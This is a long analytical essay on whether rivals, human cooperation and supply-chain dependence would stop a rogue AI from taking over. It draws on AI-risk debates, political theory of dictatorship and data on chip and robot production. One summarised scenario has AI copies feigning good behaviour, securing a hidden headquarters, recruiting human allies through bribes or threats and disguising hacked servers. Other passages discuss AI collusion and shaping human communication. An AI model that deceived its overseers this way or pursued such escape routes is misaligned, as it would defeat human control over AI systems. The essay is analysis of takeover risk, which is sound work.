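# Competing powers and mutual dependence as a check on AI takeover

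## The argument that a rogue AI would face other powers

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over society's main decisions against people's will, and people cannot take it back. Most writing about this danger concerns the goals of AI systems, particularly whether developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend. A separate dispute is whether a very capable system could take power if developers failed and it pursued its own goals. Some writers think it would probably still lose, for roughly the same reason most would-be dictators do. They argue that it would need other people's cooperation, and that governments, companies, citizens and other AI systems have their own interests and already hold nearly everything of value.

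An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A rogue AI also acts on its own goals, against the instructions and interests of those responsible for it. A misaligned system might not go rogue for years, simply because it would lose too much by misbehaving. Leverage is what one side can withhold from the other, or the harm it can do, if the two fail to agree. An actor has a decisive lead when it can overpower all the others combined.

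The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI system could gain a lot of power-to without anyone else losing any. Bales's example is a researcher who cures cancer, grows rich and leaves everyone else healthier. So someone who expects a rogue AI to face other powers can also expect AI systems to become very strong. They claim only that this strength won't lead to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over the shape civilisation takes.

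### The argument in steps

No single author sets it out in exactly this way, but the reasoning runs as follows.

1. A rogue AI starts with few resources. The computers it runs on belong to somebody else, and it has no money, factories or weapons, and no legal right to hold any.
2. Taking control of society would require far more than that, and nearly all of it is in other hands. The AI would have to buy it, talk people out of it, or seize it.
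3. The people and organisations that hold those resources want to keep them.
4. Many of them have AI systems of their own, which cuts into whatever advantage in intelligence the rogue system enjoys.
5. A system weaker than everyone it threatens combined would lose an open fight with them, and it gains more by working within the existing rules.

Conclusion: an AI takeover is unlikely, even if some AI systems are misaligned and more intelligent than any human being.

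Bales provides much of the reasoning for the last step. A system that used force would invite retaliation from people, aided by whatever AI systems they still controlled. Those systems would narrow the gap between people and the rogue system even if they were less sophisticated than it. If several AI systems were competing for power, people could also ally with some against others. Given those risks, the system might do better to trade. Bales presents this as a complication for the argument that AI will disempower humanity, and leaves open how likely it is.

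The conclusion covers takeover and nothing milder. A rogue system could fail to take over and still do enormous damage in the attempt.

### From the 2008 debate to Bostrom

The dispute took its present form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very rapidly. In a wiki entry on the debate, Dai and Crowley also list a second, live debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014.

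According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI's development to resemble the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the change to be extremely fast. In Hanson's view, various people would improve various technologies over decades, building on each other's inventions, and nobody could say exactly when the change happened.

They were arguing about speed, but speed largely determines how many powers there are. If progress comes from many contributors over many years, every serious developer has systems nearly as capable as the leader's, and a system that turned on its owners would face near-equals. If one system goes from ordinary to overwhelming within days, no other is strong enough to resist it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the two outcomes their standard names. One actor might gain a "decisive strategic advantage"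 (the decisive lead described above) and use it to form a "singleton", a single power at the top of the world order. Or the world might stay "multipolar", with several AI systems or their owners competing and none able to subdue the rest.

A modern version of Hanson's side of the argument does not depend on AI progress taking decades. A commenter on *The Problem*, a later essay on the danger of AI, imagines systems about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security existing for several years before any wildly superhuman system. The superhuman system would then arrive in a very different world from ours, so an argument that it would take over would be incomplete if it considered only today's defences.

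### Intelligence without resources

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 book review by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Understanding AI. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI, one well beyond the best human minds, would kill everyone. Lee concedes more than most sceptics do. He thinks progress over the next decade will be fast enough that people should take superhuman AI seriously now, and he agrees with them that developers cannot reliably design a model to follow instructions or share human values. But he rejects the claim that superior intelligence would give an AI control over the physical world.

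Yudkowsky and Soares often compare a conflict with AI to a game of chess against a computer. Lee replies that chess gives both players equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies that don't want to give up their power. Chess also has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, while generals and biologists are constantly surprised. Lee points out that Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the workings of evolution, yet they guess that a superintelligence could work out the secrets of DNA within a week and design living factories to order. If some systems are too complex to predict, the AI has to run experiments, which take time and require laboratories that somebody already owns.

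Lee's historical example is the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped to build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped to break German codes, but none of them ended up with significant political power. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman did, because only a government could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages at that scale. But there were only a few of these scientists, and they were working for the side they wanted to win, so their careers are weak evidence of what happens when very clever people try to take over and others have to stop them. The example supports a narrower claim than Lee wants, which is that a brilliant design gives its author no control over the factory as long as other people staff it. A group that could design the bomb, run the enrichment plants and fly the aircraft without help would have been in a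 quite different position.

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the AI's weak starting position might last, because people owe their power mostly to the society around them and only slightly to their own intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would draw on the same technology as everyone else, but its owners would sell its work and keep the proceeds. It might have no property, no vote and few people willing to trust it. Grace grants that AI systems are probably better than people at absorbing information and at coordinating, and that in the long run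 they might take power if nothing else changed. She doubts that one system, or a few, only moderately above human level would win quickly.

Lee's other main point is that people can use advice from one AI to compete with another. Someone playing against a chess computer can get roughly even odds by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly better than the smartest people, and rival companies to match it within a few months. He also expects developers to still be able to give copies of a leading model different goals, through instructions or further training. The question is then whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". Lee admits that it's hard to be sure, since no such systems exist.

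This is the best idea in the review, but it relies on two things that Lee mostly takes for granted. The first is that a few months' lead is too short to matter, which depends on what the leading system can do in that time. The second is that the adviser is honest, because people who take advice from an AI that secretly favours the other side are worse off than people who take none. A copy of a rogue system with new instructions may still have the goals that made the original dangerous, and so may a rival model trained in a similar way.

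### A population instead of a genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the opposing case concisely in a 2022 post on Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argues without relying on the assumption that Lee mainly criticizes. The AI systems in his scenario are only about as capable as skilled people who work remotely from a computer, but there are a great many of them.

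The number comes from how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. Karnofsky borrows a framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would require. He supposes that training takes about 10³⁰ basic operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

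Karnofsky calls this a simplified example, and the inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend closely on them. If each copy cost ten times as much to run and training cost the same, there would still be 30 million copies, more than ten times the number of people in the US military.

A more serious difficulty is that all these copies would be running on somebody's servers, and the owner could switch them off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes a takeover harder, but argues that the copies would wait, mostly behaving well while people spread them through the economy for profit. Meanwhile they would acquire what he calls a headquarters, some property where they could operate safely. They might recruit human allies through bribes, threats or promises of good treatment later, and have those allies rent the servers in their own names. They might also exploit security holes to make a company's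 machines appear to be doing ordinary work. They could then expand and arm the headquarters until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Karnofsky also thinks restricting the number of AI systems wouldn't remove the danger, because a single escaped system could copy itself onto any large stock of computing power it managed to hack or rent.

Much of this plan depends on other people, and according to the argument from other powers, that is where a rogue AI is weak. But the plan doesn't require the consent of society as a whole. In the version Karnofsky starts from a single escaped system, the AI recruits only a few human allies at first. He also answers the objection that a balance of power will hold because many companies and governments will have AI. He argues that if AI systems as a group have different goals from people and are willing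 to coordinate, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans, and it makes little difference whose servers each AI started on.

Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on an assumption he openly makes for the sake of the exercise, that people consistently build AI systems which coordinate to overthrow humanity. He leaves the question of why this would happen to other posts. So he and Lee contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Lee pictures a rogue system facing people who have AI systems on their side, while Karnofsky pictures all the AI systems siding against humanity. Each is fairly convincing about his own scenario, but neither does much to show that it will happen.

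A world full of AI systems could contain very few independent powers, because a million copies of one model may all fail in the same way or pursue the same goal. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counts that as about ten minds with the power to decide almost everything.

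### The comparison with corporations

Another of Grace's arguments has drawn more replies. She takes the standard case for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals society would want, and one that cared only about revenue could do great harm. Corporations can do far more than any individual can, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future from the rest of us, but they cause problems that people and other organisations more or less keep in check. Since the reasoning leads to a false conclusion about corporations, the case for AI catastrophe must be missing a premise.

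Kuipers (2012) made the comparison before her essay appeared, writing that people already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations, and that the practical task is to make them behave as responsible members of society. Kuipers thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small.

Grace anticipates the reply that corporations are made up of humans, or aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. She says the argument about AI must then mention these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to companies. This is a fair demand, and Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, largely meets it. Even a tobacco company is full of people who "might balk" at a plan that would kill them along with everyone else. Its managers can go to prison personally. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people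 who took the legal risk would get only part of the profit. A company can put many people on a problem but can't make any of them think faster, and it's often stupider about strategy than its cleverest employee. Companies also operate among other companies of equal size, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and trading partners they can't do without.

That list mixes two kinds of restraint. Reluctant staff, nervous managers and internal muddle restrain a company from within, and an AI that consists of perfectly cooperative copies of itself would have none of them. Rivals, governments and customers restrain a company from outside, and they could restrain an AI too. To remove these outside restraints, Arbital further assumes that the AI thinks so fast that a two-month lead over its nearest competitor becomes enormous, or that it can develop its own biological or nanoscale machinery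 and so stop needing trading partners. If those assumptions hold, the corporate record gives no reassurance about AI. Otherwise, about half of Grace's comparison still applies, the part about outside pressure.

One reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects to using corporations as the example. It points out that the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company, and that anyone looking for the largest risks should look at the most powerful organisations. Including governments makes the record less reassuring, because governments have more than once seized near-total control over their own populations, although none has done so over the whole world.

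### Dependence in two directions, and what the argument requires

Mutual dependence between humans and AI involves two quantities that can change independently, though people who find the idea reassuring often treat them as one. AI's dependence on people is the share of what AI systems need, such as labour, chips, power, repair and legal standing, that only people can supply. It gives people leverage because they can refuse to supply it. People's dependence on AI is how much an economy or state would lose if someone switched off its AI systems. It gives leverage to the AI systems or to whoever controls them, because switching them off becomes more damaging.

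Early on, AI depends heavily on people, while people depend little on AI. In Karnofsky's scenario, people come to depend on AI more by default, because companies use it wherever it is profitable. AI depends on people less as robots take over physical work, and not at all once it is self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and expand its own hardware and energy supply without human labour. Kokotajlo is referring to this point when he says that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". A society that had reached it might still call its relationship with AI interdependence, although only the AI could manage without the other.

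The argument from other powers therefore depends on five conditions that may hold at one time and fail at another. Some matter more than others. An AI with a decisive lead would, by definition, defeat any alliance, whereas a self-sufficient AI without such a lead could still lose to its rivals.

1. The AI needs people. It cannot get or keep what it requires without human labour and consent.
2. Peace pays. Trading with people, or working for them, gets the AI more of what it wants than fighting them would, once it has counted the risk of losing.
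3. Rivals do not collude. Collusion here means AI systems acting together against the people they are supposed to serve; without it, the second-best AI really does help its users.
4. No one gets far ahead. No AI system, and no company or government that owns one, gains a decisive lead.
5. Defenders combine. The people and organisations that could jointly stop a rogue AI notice it in time and act together, even when each would prefer to leave the cost to somebody else.

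## How power is checked among people

The comparison between a rogue AI and a failed dictator draws on a long literature about why nobody can rule alone. Any explanation of this must also account for the many dictators who stay in office until they die of old age. How reassuring the comparison is depends on which facts about human beings keep dictators in check, since those facts may not hold for an AI.

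### Rough equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that even the physically weakest person can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". The strongest person still has to sleep and eat, which gives a secret attacker an opening, and cannot fight off ten people alone.

Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience and people who spend equal time on the same things become about equally prudent. He made an exception for science, a skill he thought very few people had.

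Hobbes thought this equality led to conflict. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so two who want the same thing become enemies, and each has a reason to strike first. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in a state of war. Rough equality therefore doesn't produce peace or freedom, but it does stop anyone from dominating a society by personal strength, so anyone who wants to rule needs the strength of other people.

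### Obedience and opinion

Around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people put up with one tyrant who has "only two eyes, only two hands". He argued that the people themselves supply the eyes that spy on them and the feet that trample their cities. He concluded that they don't need to attack the tyrant, because if they stop supporting him, he will fall like a giant statue that has lost its pedestal.

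The later part of the essay is less optimistic. La Boétie argued that five or six men who have a tyrant's ear and share in the plunder keep him in power, and that his sentries and pikes are mostly for show. Six hundred others profit under these men, and six thousand more profit under those, governing provinces and handling money. He thought the chain of people who profit might reach millions, until almost as many gain from tyranny as would prefer liberty. The inner circle's closeness to the tyrant also makes it dangerous to him. La Boétie claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards, and he named Domitian and Commodus among the rulers killed by people close to them.

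The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed far outnumber them and so always have force on their side. In his example, a sultan of Egypt could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to persuade the mamluks, the soldiers he used to force them. Hume thought the opinions that matter are that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. He treated fear as secondary, because one man's bodily force doesn't reach far, and any further power he has depends on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". For example, a guard may obey a king he despises because he expects the other guards to obey.

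Gene Sharp (1993), an American political scientist, turned these ideas into a manual for resisting dictators, written at the request of a Burmese dissident. Sharp argued that a ruler's power comes from people's belief that the regime is legitimate, their obedience, their skills, their habits and ideology, control of property and communications, and the ability to punish. All of these require cooperation from groups such as the police who make arrests and the clerks who process taxes. If enough of these groups stop cooperating for long enough, the regime loses its power, even if it responds with violence. Sharp noted that this can happen quickly. Resistance brought down the military rulers of El Salvador and Guatemala in about two weeks each in 1944, though it took ten years in Poland.

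He chose successful cases to show that resistance can work, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. He also recognized that isolated individuals can hardly ever withdraw their cooperation. Unions, churches, professional bodies and even sports clubs let people refuse together, and if a dictator has destroyed these groups or taken them over, the population is fairly helpless. La Boétie's advice to "serve no more" overlooks this problem, because he addressed it to a whole people at once, and the first person to follow it may be executed.

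### Why the inner circle stays loyal

Selectorate theory turns La Boétie's chain of favourites into a model. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, which means the electorate in a mass democracy and might mean party members in a one-party state. The winning coalition, *W*, is the people whose support a ruler must keep to stay in power.

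The leader can spend her budget on public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everybody, or on private rewards, such as monopolies and kickbacks, which go only to her coalition. She keeps whatever is left. A challenger then proposes a different division of the budget. To replace her, he has to draw away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than *W* and assemble at least *W* of his own.

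The size of the coalition determines what the leader buys. Suppose she has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can pay them $100 each, and they would rather have the money. If she needs 100, she can pay only $10 each, and they would rather have the public good. With 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

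In the model, members of a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate stay loyal because a challenger they helped into power would probably drop them. He can promise his helpers anything, but after taking office he learns whom he likes and trusts, and he rebuilds the coalition around those people. Nobody knows beforehand who they will be, so each helper's chance of keeping a place is *W/S*, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000, that is 1 in 100.

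Extending the example shows how much this helps a ruler. Suppose the $1,000 arrives every year, and the ruler pays each of ten supporters $60 and keeps $400. A challenger who spends everything he has can offer each supporter $100 in the year of the coup. A supporter who looks three years ahead gets 3 × $60 = $180 by staying loyal. If he defects, he gets $100 now and a 1 in 100 chance of $60 in each of the next two years, which makes $101.20 on average. He therefore stays, even though the challenger offered two-thirds more than the ruler pays. The ruler could cut the supporter's pay to about $34 a year before defecting became the better choice.

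If the ruler needed 500 of the 1,000, she could pay each of them only $2 a year, and a defector would have an even chance of keeping his place. Defecting would cost him almost nothing, so she would have to keep his support by governing well.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, write the ruler's advantage over a challenger as a product:

advantage = δ × (γ<sub>I</sub> − γ<sub>c</sub>) × (value of a place in the coalition − value of being outside it)

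Here δ is the weight supporters put on the future, γ<sub>I</sub> is their chance of keeping a place under the present ruler, and γ<sub>c</sub>, which equals *W/S*, is their chance under the challenger. In the example this comes to 2 × (1 − 0.01) × $60, or about $119, well above the $40 advantage of the challenger's offer.

A ruler can also reward her supporters only while she is alive. If *h* is the probability that she survives into the next period, γ<sub>I</sub> becomes *h* + (1 − *h*)γ<sub>c</sub>, because her successor may not keep her supporters in the coalition. As *h* falls towards zero, her advantage disappears. The supporter in the example switches sides once he thinks the ruler has less than about a one in three chance of surviving. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both chronically ill when their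 supporters declined to fight for them. A ruler who has only just taken office is similarly weak, because she has yet to reshuffle her coalition and her supporters don't know whether they will keep their places.

To test the idea, the two authors collected data on the health of national leaders and treated chronic illness as close to random. They found that a leader's approaching death made an overthrow much more likely, especially where the coalition was small. Economic growth improved under sick leaders in these data, which is evidence against the explanation that they were overthrown for governing worse. However, governments hide their leaders' illnesses, so researchers have to infer afterwards who knew what. The broader claims about coalition size are also in dispute. Clarke and Stone re-examined them in 2008 using the original data, and researchers have since argued partly about whether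 coalition size matters separately from other features of democracy. The logic of loyalty doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because it requires only that the rewards go to few people, that many others could take their place, and that the ruler is likely to last.

### Why subjects who agree may still do nothing

Most people outside the inner circle get no private rewards, and they might all want the ruler gone. In 1997, the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled why they may still submit. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens. He can respect the rights of both or take something from one or both. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. If both resist, he loses power. If only one does, he stays in power, and that group ends up worse off than if it had not resisted.

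To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose two groups each have wealth worth 10, the ruler takes 4 from each, and resisting costs a group 1 whether or not it works. If both groups resist, they recover their property and end with 9 each. If neither does, they have 6 each. A group that resists alone ends with 5. Each group should therefore resist if it expects the other to and submit if it doesn't, so both outcomes are stable. Two groups that hate the ruler equally, and would both be better off without him, can go on submitting for years because neither expects the other to resist, an expectation that Hume called the "presumed opinion of others".

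A ruler can make joint resistance harder by taking from only one group. The other group has 10 if it stays out and 9 if it helps the victims resist, so it needs another reason to help, such as the fear that it will be next. Rulers rely on this when they pay one part of the population to help control another, as did conquerors who recruited local allies.

Weingast argues that the groups need to agree in advance on what counts as going too far, and that a constitution can supply this agreement. Without a written limit, one group may be outraged by something another considers ordinary politics. When a president ignores a two-term limit, everyone sees the violation and knows that the others have seen it too. But a ruler can safely ignore the constitution if people don't expect each other to defend it. Elections help in a similar way. They let everyone oppose the government on the same day at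 little personal risk, and the count shows opponents how many of them there are. If a ruler cancels the vote, that also gives all of them the same signal at once.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* models leaders who face a possible revolution. They can restrict free assembly and information, which makes it hard for opponents to organise, or they can buy people off with more public goods. Their choice depends partly on the government's source of revenue. That makes sense, because silencing a busy and well-informed workforce reduces a ruler's income from taxes but not from oil.

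### Which human features do the work

Five features of would-be rulers recur in these accounts. They are about as strong as other people, they die, they can't copy themselves, they need helpers, and they can't see what those helpers privately think. AI systems share some of these features, at least for a while.

An AI that runs on one machine is weaker than almost anybody, because a technician can unplug it. Once it runs in many data centres, a lone assassin poses little threat to it, since destroying one site leaves the others working. Hobbes's argument about the mind applies even less well to AI, because it assumes that everyone has the same number of hours in which to learn. A million copies that could pool what they learned would gain more than two thousand years of experience every day. Alliances are a more durable check, because a large enough group can beat an opponent much stronger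 than any of its members, until that opponent gains a decisive lead.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an opinion essay, applies a similar idea to armies, starting from the premise that ordinary people have political power when they have military power. If so, it matters a great deal whether the dominant fighting unit of the coming decades is a young engineer with a drone or an executive with a multibillion-dollar AI model. This is too simple as history, because mass armies of riflemen also fought for Hitler and Stalin. But a government that needs millions of willing soldiers does have to keep more people content than one that doesn't.

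Whether mortality checks an AI's power depends on who controls its hardware. An AI doesn't age, and anyone with a stored copy can restart it, so once it was established in power, its supporters would never lose their reason to stay loyal because it was about to die. Early on, though, a rogue AI would be in a worse position than a sick dictator. Its developer could retrain or delete it at any time, and a person it tried to recruit would have good reason to doubt that it would be around to keep its promises. In the formula, *h* is low while other people control the hardware and close to 1 once they don't.

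People can't copy themselves, and of the limits on human power, this is the one that most clearly doesn't apply to AI. La Boétie asked where a tyrant could find enough eyes to spy on a whole people if they didn't lend him theirs. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies might do that spying. They could also do the desk work of La Boétie's six thousand officials, who governed the provinces and managed the money, but without robots they couldn't replace the soldiers, builders and electricians further down the chain. Copies with different instructions and experiences might also stop wanting the same things.

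An AI still needs human helpers for physical work. A dictator's general knows whom he serves, but someone who repairs servers or ships equipment might never learn that the customer was a rogue AI, and so wouldn't know there was any help to withdraw. Helpers who did know would have a worse bargain than the supporter in the worked example. A human challenger will need some coalition after he wins, so a defector has at least a 1 in 100 chance of a place in it. An AI that expected to become self-sufficient would need no coalition, so its recruits could expect no place later unless it happened to care about keeping its word.

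That should deter recruits, which supports the argument from other powers, though not decisively. An AI with money could pay in advance, and an AI that lied well could promise more than it meant to give. People also misjudge such offers. La Boétie retold the fable of the fox who wouldn't visit the sick lion because all the tracks led into the den and none came out, and he complained that tyrants' favourites never noticed the tracks. A human dictator who replaced his officials and soldiers with obedient AI systems would also no longer need human helpers.

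A ruler who can't tell which of his guards privately doubt him has to choose people for loyalty over competence, and he hears little honest advice. An AI would have the same problem with its human helpers, though less so if it could read everything they wrote, and it might not have the problem at all with copies of itself. But hidden opinions also protect rulers. In Weingast's model, people submit because they can't tell what the others would do, and an AI with enough influence over how people communicate could keep them from finding out.

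### People as the ruler

The analogy can also cast people as the ruler and AI systems as the subjects. Companies and governments that hand most of their work to AI systems come to resemble La Boétie's tyrant, who relies on his many subjects to see and do most things for him. If the AI systems are misaligned, the things that normally protect a population from its ruler become dangerous to people, while the methods that keep dictators in office can help people stay in control.

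People would have some advantages that no dictator has had. They can examine the inside of an AI system, though they understand only part of what they find. They can record its messages, test it in staged situations, and restore an earlier version if a later one goes wrong. Weingast's coordination problem would also help people. AI systems that wanted to rebel would each need to know that enough others would join in, and their owners could restrict how they communicate.

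The way a ruler buys loyalty in selectorate theory carries over less well to AI. It requires subjects who want something the ruler can give and take away, and it's unclear whether an AI would regard continued use as a reward. It also requires supporters who worry about being replaced, and a copy of an AI that cared only about what the copies achieve together would not worry about that. And if every copy reasons alike, each can guess what the others will do without communicating, which Weingast's two groups could not do.

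A parody on the discussion forum LessWrong argues that rebellion against dictators is inevitable, although dictatorships are in fact common. It follows the outline of a serious essay, which argued that training powerful AI will lead to catastrophe by default unless there are fundamental advances, with dictators in place of developers and large countries in place of AI systems. According to the parody, the parts of a country pursue their own goals, new circumstances keep changing what they can do, fear and suppression are an imprecise way of securing loyalty, and no ruler can oversee everything, so dictatorships should be rare. One reader counted about 55 authoritarian leaders in 2015, of whom 11 were at least 69 years old and apparently on course to die of natural causes.

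Imperfect loyalty doesn't automatically lead to a successful revolt. Dictators stay in power even though their subjects are collectively stronger than they are and often dislike them, because supporters fear losing their positions and opponents can't coordinate. Anyone who argues that misaligned AI systems would certainly overthrow people has to explain why neither a similar fear nor difficulty coordinating would hold them back.

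The parody works less well as reassurance, because the relevant measure is how long a particular ruler lasts, not how many dictatorships exist at a given moment. A successful coup usually replaces one dictator with another and leaves the count unchanged. If a dictator had a 5% chance of being overthrown each year, he would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years and about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Such a world could always have many dictators, even though few of them would last fifty years. An AI takeover is by definition something people can't reverse, so humanity is in the position of the individual dictator and would have to avoid being overthrown every year.

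Dictators who survived have also had to make concessions to stay in power. Several readers of the parody pointed out that hardly any dictator rules unchecked, since he has to satisfy his most capable subjects. If people stayed in charge of AI systems on those terms, they would be giving money and influence to systems with other goals, which falls well short of controlling them.

One reader argued that a population of superintelligent systems would be smarter than humanity, whereas a human population tends to be less smart than its smartest members. Another replied that the AI systems might be numerous but only slightly smarter than people, and that dictators already rule many people who are smarter than they are. This reply is reasonable for AI systems that are only slightly smarter than people, but it doesn't apply to much more capable ones.

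Another reader expected that people would be able to read AI systems' parameters and communications, but thought these two advantages clearly insufficient because there would be too much data for people to interpret unaided. People would need other AI systems to read it for them. Those overseers would be in the position of Hume's mamluks, and people would have to be sure of their loyalty before relying on them to control the other systems.

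## What AI systems still need from people

The people an AI depends on are mostly electricians, lorry drivers, miners and factory engineers who have never thought of themselves as helping an AI. They have leverage over it only if machines can't do their jobs, and how much depends on how soon the AI would be harmed if they stopped working.

### The chain behind a running model

The online atlas Globaia divides AI's physical supply chain into 109 stages, from raw minerals to finished services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

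The most urgent need is electricity. Large data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), and their demand swings quickly enough to strain the grid. People staff the power stations, repair the lines and balance supply against demand. Software could take over most of the balancing, which is desk work. Repairing lines after a storm without people would require robots that can climb, dig and work on equipment of every age and make. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would need fewer people, but people would still have to make replacement panels and batteries.

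Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, puts the constant draw of one AI processor at 700 watts, so 20,000 of them give off 14 megawatts. Technicians maintain the pumps and liquid-cooling loops that carry the heat away, and they replace failed servers. Robots might take over these jobs fairly early, because the owner of a data centre can redesign the building around them, which nobody can do for a whole country's power lines.

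Processors also wear out, after about five to seven years according to a blog post by AI Impacts. If a fleet's chips were evenly spread in age and each lasted six years, half would be gone after three years without replacements, and all after six. An AI could slow the loss by keeping spares in storage. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) suggests that it could also compress itself into smaller models to fit more copies on the same hardware. Refusing to make an AI more chips might therefore take years to have an effect, whereas cutting off its electricity would stop it as soon as its backup power ran out.

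Making those chips is probably the hardest job to take over. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Dutch company ASML as uniquely important in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is central to making advanced chips and packaging them, which means joining processor and memory into one unit. According to the personal website's estimate, TSMC can package about 680,000 wafers in 2026, and the shortage will last until at least 2029. The website also reports that the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold all they could produce through 2026. Customers who lose one of these suppliers can't switch quickly, because qualifying another supplier or process for production takes a long time, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*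 (2026) points out.

Much of what chip workers know has never been written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee considered what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings one particular machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more general systems could work out the rest by trial and error. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng takes a firmer position than Lee, arguing that unwritten knowledge, the lithography monopoly and factories costing $20–40 billion tie even a superintelligence to a working human economy. These are real obstacles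 for any company that tries to enter the business today, but it is harder to say how long they would delay an AI much better at engineering than people are.

Mining and transport employ people in far more places. A handful of countries supply most of the rare earths, gallium and quartz that chip factories use, according to Globaia's *AI Backbone* (2026), and roughly 600 undersea cable systems carry about 99% of internet traffic between continents. Self-driving lorries and excavators could do much of the work on land. But Lee argues that machines will often do 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person, who has to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

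People also build the data centres, power stations and chip factories. General-purpose robots could replace them, but people currently build the robots too. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated output for the research group Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
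| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The trend for humanoids starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or marketing, since they can't yet do much useful work. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that slows a motor down to give it enough force to lift a limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire current output of reducers, they could build roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. An AI that wanted to replace human workers with robots would first need more people to build and run the factories. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, some 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the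 lines.

### Whether anyone would notice the factory

An AI can't sign a lease or apply for a building permit in its own name, so it needs a person or a company to do it. Lee relied partly on this in 2023 when he answered Karnofsky's suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. In the comments under an earlier essay of his in Understanding AI, Lee asked what an AI with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers would do next.

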